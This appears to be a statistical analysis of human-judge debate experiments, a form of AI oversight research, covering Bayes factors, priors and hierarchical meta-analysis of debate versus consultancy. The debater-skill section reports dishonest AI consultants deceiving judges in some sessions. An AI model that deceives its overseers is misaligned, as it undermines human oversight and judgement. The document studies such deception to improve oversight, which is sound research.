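A prior usually has less influence on the estimate of an effect as data accumulate. But the prior under the alternative hypothesis still influences a Bayes factor however large the study is, because the likelihood under the alternative is averaged over every effect size that the prior allows, including those that fit the data poorly. The table shows how much the choice of prior changes the Bayes factors for Michael and colleagues' two comparisons. A factor below 1 is evidence against the hypothesis in the column heading.

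| Prior standard deviation | Human sessions: factor for an effect | Human sessions: probability that debate is better, if there is an effect | AI sessions: factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 89% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 95% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 97% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 98% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 98% | 12 |

Someone who wanted to present the AI sessions as strong evidence of no effect could use a prior standard deviation of 5. This prior is strange, though its width may seem open-minded. If accuracy after consultancy is 74%, it gives a 32% probability that debate either raises accuracy above 99.7% or lowers it below 2%. The data easily rule out effects this large, so the Bayes factor favors no effect. An infinitely wide prior would make that factor infinite whatever the data were. Flat priors, which work well for estimation, are therefore useless for testing a point null. Robert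 (2013) discusses this problem at length in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*.

The **Lindley paradox**, which Dennis Lindley described in 1957, comes from the same formula. The penalty depends only on the ratio of the prior's standard deviation to the standard error, so shrinking the standard error has the same effect as widening the prior. Suppose Michael and colleagues had collected 100 times as many human judgments, 25,000 in all, and had again found p = 0.04. The standard error and the observed effect would both be a tenth as large, making the effect a little over one percentage point. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayes factor would be 2.1 in favour of no effect. With 10,000 times as many judgments and the same p-value, it would be 21. A significance test would reject the null hypothesis at all three sample sizes.

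The two methods give different results because the p-value depends only on how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, while the Bayes factor also depends on how surprising they would be if there were one. A gain of one-tenth of a percentage point is surprising if debate has no effect, but it is even more surprising if debate has an effect of the size people usually have in mind.

*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) shows that the paradox disappears under priors that express complete indifference to the sample size. For debate, it seems better to base the prior standard deviation on what people expect and then vary it. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) recommends plotting the Bayes factor against the prior standard deviation, so that readers can find the value for the prior they consider reasonable. For the human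 sessions, the Bayes factor is about 2 for every prior standard deviation between 0.25 and 1, so the conclusion that the evidence is weak is fairly secure.

### Interval nulls

In practice, most people want to know whether the effect of debate is too small to matter, rather than whether it is exactly zero. An **interval null** is the hypothesis that the effect lies inside a range around zero, bounded by the smallest effect of interest in each direction.

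If the smallest effect of interest is five percentage points, the range on the log odds scale is roughly −0.3 to 0.3 when accuracy is just under 80%. The Bayes factor is the odds that the effect is inside this range after seeing the data, divided by the odds before, and calculating it requires only one prior for the effect. *A tutorial on generalizing the default Bayesian t-test via posterior sampling* (Faulkenberry, 2018) explains how to do this by counting random draws. For Michael and colleagues' AI sessions, a prior standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 45% probability that the effect is inside the range, and the data raise it to 66%. The odds rise from 0.82 to 1.91, so the Bayes factor is 2.3.

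For Recchia and colleagues' guidelines, an interval null makes the evidence look far stronger. With a range of five percentage points either way and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 4 points, the Bayes factor in favour of a negligible effect is about 5,000. It would still be about 19 if the standard error were twice as large. With the same prior, the factor in favour of an effect of exactly zero was 1.9. The factors differ because a loss of one or two points counts as evidence against exactly zero but is within the range of effects too small to matter. The guidelines may well have done slight harm, but they almost certainly did not change accuracy by five points on these questions.

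*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that interval nulls also make the Lindley paradox harmless in practice. In the example with 25,000 judgments, the effect would probably not be zero, but it would certainly be under five points, and that bound would settle whether to pay for another debater.

Bayes factors still depend on the prior. For the AI sessions, raising the prior standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 increases the Bayes factor for a negligible effect from 2.3 to 4.3, but lowers the posterior probability of a negligible effect from 66% to 57%. The wider prior gives a negligible effect a lower initial probability, so the data raise its odds by a larger factor. Anyone who saw only the Bayes factors would think the wider prior had made a negligible effect more likely.

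### Testing or estimating

Some Bayesian statisticians would avoid all of these calculations and report the posterior for the effect. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, has long argued that effects in the social sciences are hardly ever exactly zero, so the hypothesis of zero effect is not worth testing. He also objects that Bayes factors depend heavily on features of the prior that barely affect the posterior. In the table above, increasing the prior standard deviation from 1 to 5 hardly changes the probability that debate is better, but the Bayes factor goes from favouring an effect to favouring none. John Kruschke, a psychologist at Indiana University, recommends comparing the posterior interval with a "region of practical equivalence" around zero, which is the same kind of range used in an interval null.

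One defense of Bayes factors is that a point null is only a convenient stand-in for a "very small" effect. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that spreading the null over a small interval makes little difference to the factor. In the AI sessions, replacing a null of exactly zero with a normal curve that has a standard deviation of 0.05 changes the factor only in the second decimal place. The approximation fails once the standard error is as small as the effects that count as negligible.

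On sensitivity to the prior, Dienes replies that a Bayes factor *should* penalize a vague theory, because a theory that would have fitted almost any result deserves little credit for fitting the one that occurred. Kass and Raftery say it is important and feasible to check how much conclusions depend on the prior. In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues instead proposed a default prior for everyone to use. Defaults make it harder to choose a prior that gives a convenient answer. But Faulkenberry complains that they force a one-size-fits-all test on researchers, and Dienes adds that science has no default theory for such a prior to represent.

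Dienes's main argument against relying on intervals is that they require a smallest effect of interest, which is often the hardest thing for a theory to specify. A Bayes factor needs only a rough idea of how large the effect would be. In a simulation of 25 repeats of the same experiment, with a real effect and a 50% chance of detecting it each time, 14 results were non-significant. Thirteen of those had a Bayes factor between ⅓ and 3, so researchers would have concluded that they needed more data, without having to decide which effects were too small to matter. The other non-significant result, with p = 0.056, had a Bayes factor of 3.3 in favour of an effect.

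That argument is persuasive for psychological theories but weaker here. Someone has to pay for a debate, so the smallest worthwhile gain can be calculated from its cost and the harm done by wrong answers. Estimation also shows how much accuracy a second debater is likely to add, which is what a buyer would want to know.

The disagreement affects the conclusions. If an effect of exactly zero starts with a probability of 50%, and the prior standard deviation under the alternative is 0.5, Michael and colleagues' human sessions leave a 31% probability that debate has no effect. Estimation with the same normal prior gives exactly zero no probability from the start, and the chance that debate is no better than consultancy is 5%. The gap comes almost entirely from reserving half of the initial probability for zero. That is hard to justify for debate and consultancy, which differ in so many ways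 that there is almost certainly some effect on accuracy, however small.

Estimation is therefore the better main analysis for these experiments. Bayes factors are still useful for checking claims that a protocol makes no difference, because they show more clearly than a p-value how strongly a null result like the one from the AI sessions supports such a claim.

### Why Bayes factors do not simply multiply

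Multiplying the Bayes factors from separate studies does not combine their evidence correctly, although multiplying their likelihoods for a fixed effect size does. Each of the five invented experiments from the first section had 80% accuracy after debate and 70% after consultancy. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, each gives a Bayes factor of 1.38 for an effect, and the product of the five factors is about 5. But if all five measured the same effect, their pooled data give a factor of 122.

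Multiplying the separate Bayes factors from the five experiments penalizes the alternative hypothesis five times for its wide prior. The penalty is appropriate for the first experiment, because the effect could plausibly have been anywhere from strongly harmful to strongly helpful. After that experiment, large harmful effects are no longer plausible, so the alternative should make a sharper prediction about the second. But each separate factor is calculated from the original prior, which ignores what the earlier experiments showed.

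The correct procedure is to use the posterior from each study as the prior for the next, which can change which hypothesis a study supports. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found a log odds ratio of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.31. Taken alone, with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, this result favours no effect by 1.2 to 1. Suppose instead that the study measured the same effect as Michael and colleagues' human sessions. The prior under the alternative is then the posterior from those sessions, which is centred on 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.27. The estimate of 0.36 is close to that centre, so the second study now favours an effect by 1.43 to 1. Multiplying this by the factor of 2.25 from Michael and colleagues' sessions gives a combined factor of 3.2, whereas multiplying the two separate factors would give 1.9.

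Published advice on multiplying Bayes factors across studies differs because it rests on different assumptions. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) warns that Bayes factors are not generally multiplicative across independent studies and that multiplying them can be misleading. *The Bayes factor surface for searches for new physics* (2024) multiplies them, but notes that when experiments share unknown parameters, the result is exact only if the posterior from one experiment became the prior for the next. *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) multiplies the marginal likelihoods of replicated studies and presents this as an advantage over p-values. If each study uses the original prior, this method assumes that the true effects in the studies are independent of each other, which is an odd assumption for replications.

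Assuming that the effects in different studies are unrelated can be reasonable when the studies test one broad theory in very different ways. *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2023) describes a method for that situation, which updates the probability of each hypothesis from study to study but does not update the effect size. With normal priors centred on zero, the product of the studies' Bayes factors compares "debate has no effect in any study" with "debate has an unrelated effect in each study, as likely to be harmful as helpful". The average effect is zero under both hypotheses, so even a very large product would not show that debate helps on average.

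*The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025) argues that updating from study to study requires a joint model of all the studies. Such a model can provide much stronger evidence than the studies do individually. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* reanalysed experiments on agreement attraction, a kind of error in matching verbs to their subjects. The individual studies gave little evidence of the effect, but a joint model gave a Bayes factor above 100. The debate experiments differ in their tasks, debaters and judges, so their true effects probably differ too. If so, the posterior from one study is too narrow to use as the prior for the next, and how much to widen it depends on how much the effects vary between studies.

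## Pooling the studies with a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the average effect of debate across studies and how much the true effect varies from one study to the next. The more the true effect varies, the less we can infer about it in one study from the results of another.

No published meta-analysis of the human-judge debate experiments appears to exist as of December 2026, though one may have been missed. Papers that summarize this evidence discuss the studies individually. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites three experiments for the claim that judges do worse with a 50/50 consultant than with a debate, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews earlier experiments and calls their results mixed. The closest pooled analysis is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI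 collaboration, but it addresses a different question, whether people working with AI do better than the better of the two alone.

The estimates below are therefore own calculations from the counts recovered earlier, except where a sentence credits a study.

### Two sources of variation

The simplest way to pool studies is to assume that they all measured the same true effect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) does this for two experiments on whether people choose differently when an AI, rather than chance, predicts their choice. It averages the two log odds ratios, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. This fixed-effect analysis is reasonable for two experiments that used the same task, but much harder to defend for experiments on science-fiction stories, COVID-19 claims and computer code.

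A random-effects analysis lets the true effect differ between studies. In the words of *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), the pooled result is then "the mean of a distribution of true effects". The usual version has two lines:

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> ~ Normal(θ<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

θ<sub>*i*</sub> ~ Normal(μ, τ)

In the first line, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the log odds ratio observed in study *i*, θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the true effect in that study, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the standard error of *d*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the second line, the true effects follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The fixed-effect analysis is the special case in which τ is zero.

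τ is easier to interpret when translated into accuracy. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time after consultancy and the average log odds ratio for debate is 0.44. If τ is 0.1, accuracy after debate would be between 75% and 81% in about 95% of settings. If τ is 0.5, the range would be 58% to 91%, so debate would make judges much less accurate in some settings and remove most of their errors in others.

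### Shrinkage

If μ and τ were known, the second line of the model would serve as a prior for the true effect in each study. The posterior mean is then the same kind of weighted average as in the single-study calculations, with a weight of 1/*s*² for the study's own result and 1/τ² for the overall mean:

(*d*/*s*² + μ/τ²) / (1/*s*² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by *s*²τ² gives a simpler form:

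(1 − *B*) × *d* + *B* × μ, where *B* = *s*²/(*s*² + τ²)

The shrinkage weight *B* is the fraction of the distance to the overall mean that the model moves a study's result. It is close to 0 for a precise study and close to 1 for a very noisy one. When τ is zero, *B* is 1 for every study and they all get the same estimate. When τ is very large, *B* is near 0 and each study's estimate stays close to its own result.

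The formula for μ follows from the same two lines. An observed result differs from μ both because the study's true effect differs from μ and because of sampling error. Its variance around μ is therefore *s*² + τ², and its weight in the average is 1/(*s*² + τ²).

The standard example comes from *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981) by the statistician Donald Rubin. Eight American schools had each tested a coaching programme for the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance exam. The estimated gains were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. The first school's gain of 28 points is the largest, but its standard error is 15 points. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all eight schools had the same gain, which it estimates at 7.7 points. That assumption seems too strong, since the programmes were not identical.

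Partial pooling gives an answer between those two, and τ determines where it falls. If τ is 5 points, *B* for the first school is 225/(225 + 25) = 0.9, and its estimated gain drops from 28 points to about 10. If τ is 10 points, *B* is 0.69 and the estimate is about 14. The eight results differ slightly less than we would expect from sampling error alone, so the usual estimate of τ is zero, but they are also quite compatible with a τ of 5 or 10.

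### Preparing the debate results

The pool contains the six comparisons of debate with ordinary consultancy from the earlier table of effects, totaling 2,474 judgments. One standard error needs correcting first, because Rahman and colleagues had each person judge several sessions. Multiplying each arm's variance by its design effect, using the larger of the two intraclass correlations considered earlier (0.12), raises their standard error from 0.14 to 0.19.

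Khan and colleagues had far more judgments per person, about 45, but their result needs less correction. Each judge and each question appeared about equally often under every protocol, so most of the variation between judges and between questions cancels out in the comparison. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* has one judgment per person, so it needs no correction for repeated judges.

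The study by Michael and colleagues is an intermediate case. Applying the larger correlation to both of its rows, as if all 19 participants had judged equal shares, changes the pooled estimate by less than 0.01. The calculations below therefore do not adjust its standard errors.

Rahman and colleagues' study has a second problem, which changing the standard error can't fix. All 68 participants judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of these people to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and also better or at least more diligent. Their first answers, before any debate, were only about two points more accurate than those in the consultancy arm, which suggests that they didn't know much more about COVID-19. But people chosen for careful reasoning might learn more from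 an argument, which their first answers wouldn't show.

### The pooled estimate

With τ set to zero, the calculation is the fixed-effect weighted average. The weights add up to 86.3, and the weighted results add up to 42.6:

μ = 42.6/86.3 = 0.49

standard error = 1/√86.3 = 0.11

The next table shows how adding the correction and the largest study changes the estimate of μ. Each cell gives the estimate and its 95% interval under a flat prior on μ.

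| Data | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without Khan and colleagues, no correction | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.61) | 0.31 (−0.08 to 0.71) |
| After correcting Rahman and colleagues | 0.37 (0.10 to 0.63) | 0.31 (−0.10 to 0.71) |
| After adding Khan and colleagues | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) | 0.41 (0.07 to 0.76) |

If judges are right 70% of the time after consultancy, a log odds ratio of 0.49 means they are right 79% of the time after debate, and 0.41 means 78%. The best estimate of the average gain is therefore about the same for both values of τ, but the uncertainty differs. With τ at 0.3, the lower end of the interval is a gain of only one or two percentage points. With τ at 0.5, the estimated log odds ratio is 0.36 and the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.85, which includes no effect.

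The correction to Rahman and colleagues' standard error hardly matters when τ is 0.3. The variance between studies (τ² = 0.09) is then much larger than their study's sampling variance, which the correction raises from 0.02 to 0.036. More judgments in one experiment help little when the main uncertainty is whether other experiments would find the same thing.

The next table shows what each row contributes. The last column is the partially pooled estimate for that study, using the shrinkage formula.

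| Experiment | Observed effect | Standard error | Weight if τ = 0 | Weight if τ = 0.3 | Estimate after shrinkage (τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human sessions | 0.65 | 0.32 | 11% | 16% | 0.52 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI sessions | −0.13 | 0.39 | 8% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.18 | 36% | 26% | 0.64 |
| New York University pilots | −1.56 | 1.17 | 1% | 2% | 0.29 |
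| Rahman and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.19 | 32% | 25% | 0.44 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | 0.36 | 0.31 | 12% | 17% | 0.39 |

The average falls as τ rises because the weights become more equal. The study by Khan and colleagues, which has the largest positive effect, gets less weight, and the two rows that favour consultancy get more. This is common in meta-analyses where the big studies have the most favourable results.

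The coding pilots show how strongly shrinkage acts on a tiny study. Their observed effect is a large advantage for consultancy, but *B* is 0.94, so the model puts almost all the weight on the other studies and estimates a modest advantage for debate. The estimate for the AI sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment also changes sign. This new estimate is a prediction based mainly on other studies, not evidence that debate helped those judges. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, one has no reason to expect a larger effect in one particular study than in another. Anyone who already thought that GPT-4 was too weak a debater in 2023 for debate to help has a reason to reject that assumption for those sessions.

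### Checks on the inputs

With τ held at 0.3, leaving out one row at a time gives averages from 0.31 (without Khan and colleagues) to 0.50 (without Michael and colleagues' AI sessions). If accuracy after consultancy is 70%, that is a gain of six to nine percentage points. The average stays positive whichever row is left out, but the evidence that it is positive is noticeably weaker without Khan and colleagues, as the middle row of the first table shows.

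Changes to individual results affect the pooled average less. Replacing the raw effect for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* with the one adjusted for unequal starting points (0.49) raises the average from 0.41 to 0.44. Subtracting the difference in first answers from Rahman and colleagues' effect lowers the average to 0.39, and leaving their study out gives 0.40. The selection of better judges for the debates is a serious flaw in that study, but including the study barely changes the pooled average.

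The six rows are not independent, because the same people judged both sets of sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment. A common remedy is a three-level model, which adds a layer for results that come from the same experiment or paper. *AutoAnalysis* and *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* both use one. Here only one paper contributes two rows, so a three-level model would have almost no data for estimating the extra layer. A simpler check is to average those two rows into one before pooling, which gives 0.43.

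A three-level model would be worthwhile if we added Khan and colleagues' seven earlier experiments to the pool. Khan and colleagues report that accuracy after static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across their experiments, and that combining all 3,315 judgments gives results comparable to the final test alone. But they present the separate results as a chart, without counts for each protocol. Seven experiments by one team, with the same judges and the same kind of question, would also provide little evidence about how debate works elsewhere.

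A sceptical prior on μ has a larger effect than any of these changes. With τ at 0.3, the moderately sceptical prior from the single-study analysis (standard deviation 0.5) lowers the average from 0.41 to 0.37, and the very sceptical one (0.25) lowers it to 0.27. An average of 0.27 corresponds to a gain of about five percentage points from 70%. Under the very sceptical prior, the average effect still has a 97% probability of being positive, compared with 89% when the same prior was applied to Michael and colleagues' human sessions alone.

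### How much do the effects really vary?

The classical check for heterogeneity starts with Cochran's Q. To compute it, we divide each study's distance from the fixed-effect average by that study's standard error, then square the results and add them up. If all the studies measured the same effect, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one. Here Q is 7.7, against an expected 5, and the p-value is about 0.17, so a significance test would not detect heterogeneity.

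A widely used formula by DerSimonian and Laird turns the excess into an estimate of τ:

τ² = (7.7 − 5)/63.4 = 0.043, so τ = 0.21

The number 63.4 is Σw − (Σw²/Σw), where the w are the weights. A related measure, I², is the share of Q above its expected value, here 2.7/7.7 = 35%.

Much of that excess comes from the coding pilots, which supply 40 of the 2,474 judgments. Without them, the estimate of τ falls to 0.10 and I² to 13%. The normal approximation is also least accurate for the pilots, because their consultancy arm has only one wrong judgment. Restricted maximum likelihood, another standard method, gives the pilots less influence and estimates τ at about 0.09 with all six rows included. The classical estimates are therefore all fairly small, and readers could easily take them as a sign that the studies agree.

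They are weak evidence of agreement, for the same reason as in the eight schools. Most of the standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.4, so sampling error alone would scatter the results widely and make a true variation of 0.2 or 0.3 hard to detect. If τ were 0.3, Q would average 5 + 0.09 × 63.4 = 10.7, which is below the 11.1 needed for significance. The test would miss variation of that size more often than not.

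The likelihood shows more directly how weakly the data constrain τ. When we average over all possible values of μ, the data are only 1.4 times as probable if τ is 0 as if it is 0.3, and 2.9 times as probable as if it is 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for τ, which contains the values that a test based on Q would not reject, runs from 0 to about 1.9. Excluding the pilots reduces the upper end to about 0.9, but a τ of 0.9 would still allow debate to be very helpful in one setting and quite harmful in another.

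*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* also reports Q and I², for two studies. With so few studies, these statistics can reveal only a very large difference between their results. Six studies are better than two, but Q and I² become informative only with many more studies or much more precise ones.

### Choosing a prior for τ

Because the data leave τ so uncertain, it would be a mistake to treat any single value as correct. A Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior and averages the results over its posterior. With six studies, the choice of prior has some influence on the results.

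Before Andrew Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006), analysts often used an inverse-gamma prior for τ² with parameters close to zero, believing it was uninformative. Gelman showed that when τ may be near zero, the results depend on exactly how small those parameters are. In the eight schools example, he found that a flat prior on τ itself worked well. With only the first three schools, the flat prior left too much probability on absurdly large values, so he recommended a half-Cauchy prior. This is the right half of a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, so it favours small values without excluding large ones.

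A half-normal prior has much shorter tails. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter in Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2021), Röver and colleagues discuss choosing its scale based on what the effects mean in practice, and treat scales of 0.5 and 1 as reasonable for log odds ratios. A scale of 0.5 puts 95% of the prior probability for τ below 0.98. That seems wide enough for debate, because a τ near 1 would mean the effect of adding an opponent is almost unpredictable from one setting to another.

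The table compares these choices, again with a flat prior on μ. Its first row uses the default from the simplest example in the HiBayES guide.

| Prior for τ | Posterior median of τ | Average effect μ | 95% interval for μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.71 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.76 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | −0.07 to 0.78 |
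| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.76 |

The half-Cauchy and half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 give nearly identical results, though the first puts 30% of its probability above 1 and the second only 5%. Six studies are enough to make values above 1 unlikely, so the shape of the prior's tail matters little. Its scale matters more, and the HiBayES default is too narrow for six studies, as it was for small groups of judgments, so the interval it produces is misleadingly narrow.

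A scale of 0.5 is the best of these choices for the main result. The posterior for τ then has a median of 0.19, with 95% of its probability below 0.59. The prior median was 0.34, so the studies have shifted belief towards smaller variation but are far from showing that there is none.

The average effect under this prior is 0.44, and the gain in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. Judges who are right 60% of the time after consultancy would be right about 70% of the time after debate. Those at 70% would reach 78%, and those at 80% would reach 86%.

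### The Hartung–Knapp adjustment

Researchers who use classical methods face the same problem. The ordinary random-effects interval is calculated as if a single estimate of τ were exact. With τ estimated at 0.21, the average is 0.44 and the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73, which is too narrow because the estimate of τ could easily be wrong.

The Hartung–Knapp adjustment rescales the standard error according to how widely the results scatter around the average, which here raises it from 0.147 to 0.160. It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from a *t* distribution, which is 2.57 for six studies. The interval becomes 0.03 to 0.85.

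The lower end of the adjusted interval almost matches that of the Bayesian interval with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5. Under both methods, an average effect close to zero remains just about possible. The adjustment has a known weakness when there are few studies. If their results happen to lie very close together, the rescaling can make the interval narrower than the ordinary one, and the apparent precision is then partly due to chance.

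### Averaging over models

The strength of the pooled evidence against the claim that debate makes no difference depends heavily on whether the model lets the effect vary between studies. With a normal prior on μ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayes factor in favour of a nonzero average effect is about 4,800 if τ is fixed at zero, but only 3.6 if τ has a half-normal prior of scale 0.5.

The gap is so large because the random-effects version of "no effect" only requires the average effect to be zero, so debate can still help in some studies and harm in others. Khan and colleagues' strong result is nearly impossible if debate never makes any difference, but much less surprising if effects vary and theirs happened to be a study where debate helped.

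*A Primer on Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis* (2021) by Gronau and colleagues avoids having to choose between the two versions. The method gives four models equal prior probability and then weights them by how well they predicted the data. Applied to the six rows with the priors above, it gives these results:

| Model | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| No effect in any study | 25% | 0.01% |
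| Same effect in every study | 25% | 54% |
| Effects vary around zero | 25% | 10% |
| Effects vary around a non-zero average | 25% | 36% |

Adding the second and fourth rows gives a 90% probability of a non-zero average effect, which is a Bayes factor of about 9. This is much smaller than 4,800 but a better summary, because few people would be confident that the effect is exactly the same for stories and COVID-19 claims. Adding the last two rows gives a 46% probability that effects vary, down slightly from the prior of 50%. The Bayes factor against heterogeneity is only 1.2, so the studies provide almost no evidence about whether the effects vary.

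The earlier objection to point nulls applies to the 10% for "effects vary around zero". But if the results of these six comparisons can be taken at face value, the claim that debate had no effect in any of them is no longer tenable. The serious remaining alternative is that debate's effects are mixed and average out to little.

### The average effect and the effect somewhere new

The interval for μ describes the average effect across many settings. Someone about to use debate for a new task wants to know the effect in that setting, which could be better or worse than average. The predictive distribution gives the range of likely effects there. For given values of μ and τ, it is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The full version also averages over the uncertainty in both.

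With τ fixed at 0.3, the standard error of μ is 0.18, and the standard deviation for the effect in a new setting is √(0.18² + 0.3²) = 0.35, almost twice as large. More studies would shrink the standard error towards zero, but the standard deviation for a new setting could not fall below 0.3.

With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5 on τ, and accuracy after consultancy at 70%, the two distributions compare as follows:

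| | 95% interval, log odds ratio | 95% interval, accuracy after debate | Probability of a gain | Probability of a gain above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.02 to 0.76 | 70% to 83% | 98% | 87% |
| Effect in a new setting | −0.36 to 1.10 | 62% to 88% | 92% | 79% |

Debate would probably beat a 50/50 consultant in a new setting, with about a one in twelve chance of doing worse. The interval includes both a loss of eight points and a gain of almost eighteen. Anyone who needs to know whether debate works for their own task would still have to test it on that task.

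The probability of a gain in a new setting also depends on the prior for τ. It is 89% with a half-normal prior of scale 1 and over 99% with the HiBayES default. Without the data from Khan and colleagues, and with τ at 0.3, it is 80%.

These probabilities apply only to settings that resemble the ones in the pool. The new study must come from the same distribution as the old ones, which are not a random sample of oversight problems. Four of the six rows had judges who could not see a story or had no programming experience, and in five of the six the arguments came from language models released between 2023 and 2025. A study with a much more persuasive debater, or with a question on which experts disagree, might come from a different distribution, and τ would then understate the uncertainty even if it were estimated well. Whether a new setting is similar enough depends on why the effect is larger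 in some studies than in others, and a model that treats the studies as interchangeable cannot show that.

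## Why effects differ between studies, and what LLM judges can add

To predict the effect of debate in a new setting, we need to know why it was larger in some studies than in others. If debate helps mainly because the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, it may do little when the judge and debaters have the same documents. If its effect depends mainly on the debaters' skill, it may change with every new model.

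Calculations below that are not credited to a study are own calculations from the published figures.

### Meta-regression with five comparisons

Meta-regression adds features of the studies to the pooling model. Columbia Public Health's *Meta-Regression* describes it as a possible next step when a meta-analysis finds a lot of unexplained variation. With one feature, the true effect in study *i* becomes

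θ<sub>*i*</sub> ~ Normal(α + β × *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, τ)

Suppose *x* is 1 if the experiment hid a story from the judge and 0 if it didn't. Then α is the average effect without a hidden story, β is how much larger the effect is with one, and τ is the variation that remains.

The table lists some features of the five larger comparisons. It leaves out the New York University coding pilots, which had only 40 judgments.

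| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge lacked | View at the start | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human sessions | People | The story | None | Small, practised pool |
| Michael and colleagues, AI sessions | 2023 model | The story | None | Small, practised pool |
| Khan and colleagues | 2023 model | The story | None | Small, practised pool |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2024 model | Expert knowledge | Often strong | Recruited online |
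| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | 2025 model | Expert knowledge | Some | Recruited online |

With τ at 0.3, the average log odds ratio is 0.50 in the first three rows and 0.41 in the last two, so the difference, β, is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.80. This comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a feature's effect only if the feature changed the log odds ratio by about 1.0, which is more than twice the average effect of debate.

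The other problem is that the first three rows differ from the last two in every column, so the 0.09 could come from hidden text, undecided judges, practised judges or older debaters. More judgments in the same five designs would not solve this. If the model includes both hidden text (β<sub>1</sub>) and undecided judges (β<sub>2</sub>), the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Values of 0.09 and 0 fit exactly as well as 1.09 and −1. Bayesian software will still give an estimate for each, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding. With priors centred on zero, the software only divides the sum in proportion to the variances assumed in the priors.

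Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, warns in its 2010 training slides that meta-regression tends to have low power and can mislead through chance or confounding. Even with 1,955 results from 420 papers, the meta-regressions in *AutoAnalysis* cannot isolate separate causes because features overlap. Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful because the questions and judges are at least similar.

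### Debater skill

Michael and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments with both human and AI debaters. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, and dishonest AI consultants did so 13% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with half the consultants in each condition being dishonest. If so, judges were deceived in 19 of 48 sessions with dishonest human consultants and 5 of 38 with dishonest AI consultants, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01.

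The human consultants were also more convincing when they were honest. Judges believed them in about 42 of 48 sessions, compared with 28 of 38 for the AI. Skill therefore helps judges in the half of consultancies where the consultant is honest and hurts them in the other half. In this study the harm was larger, so judges were less accurate with human consultants than with AI ones. In debates, judges were more accurate with human debaters.

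Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy becomes less accurate. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about lying. Debate's log odds ratio is 0.77 higher with human debaters than with AI debaters (standard error 0.50, p-value about 0.12). The mix of participants also differed between the human and AI sessions.

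The judges' mistakes fit the same explanation. In 11 of the 24 human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 13 of the 25 wrong judgments after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would presumably happen more often if consultants were better at lying. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the experiment can't show which side of a debate gains more from skill.

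Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges (LLM judges) and rated debaters by how often they won. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judgments on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, but made little difference on other tasks.

### The debaters keep changing

The AI debaters in the larger experiments range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and the effect shows no clear trend with release date. A straight line fitted to the four results, with τ at 0.3, rises by 0.04 a year (95% interval −0.39 to 0.47). For a debater released in November 2026, the line predicts an average effect of about 0.5, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.7. Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the tasks and judges changed along with the models.

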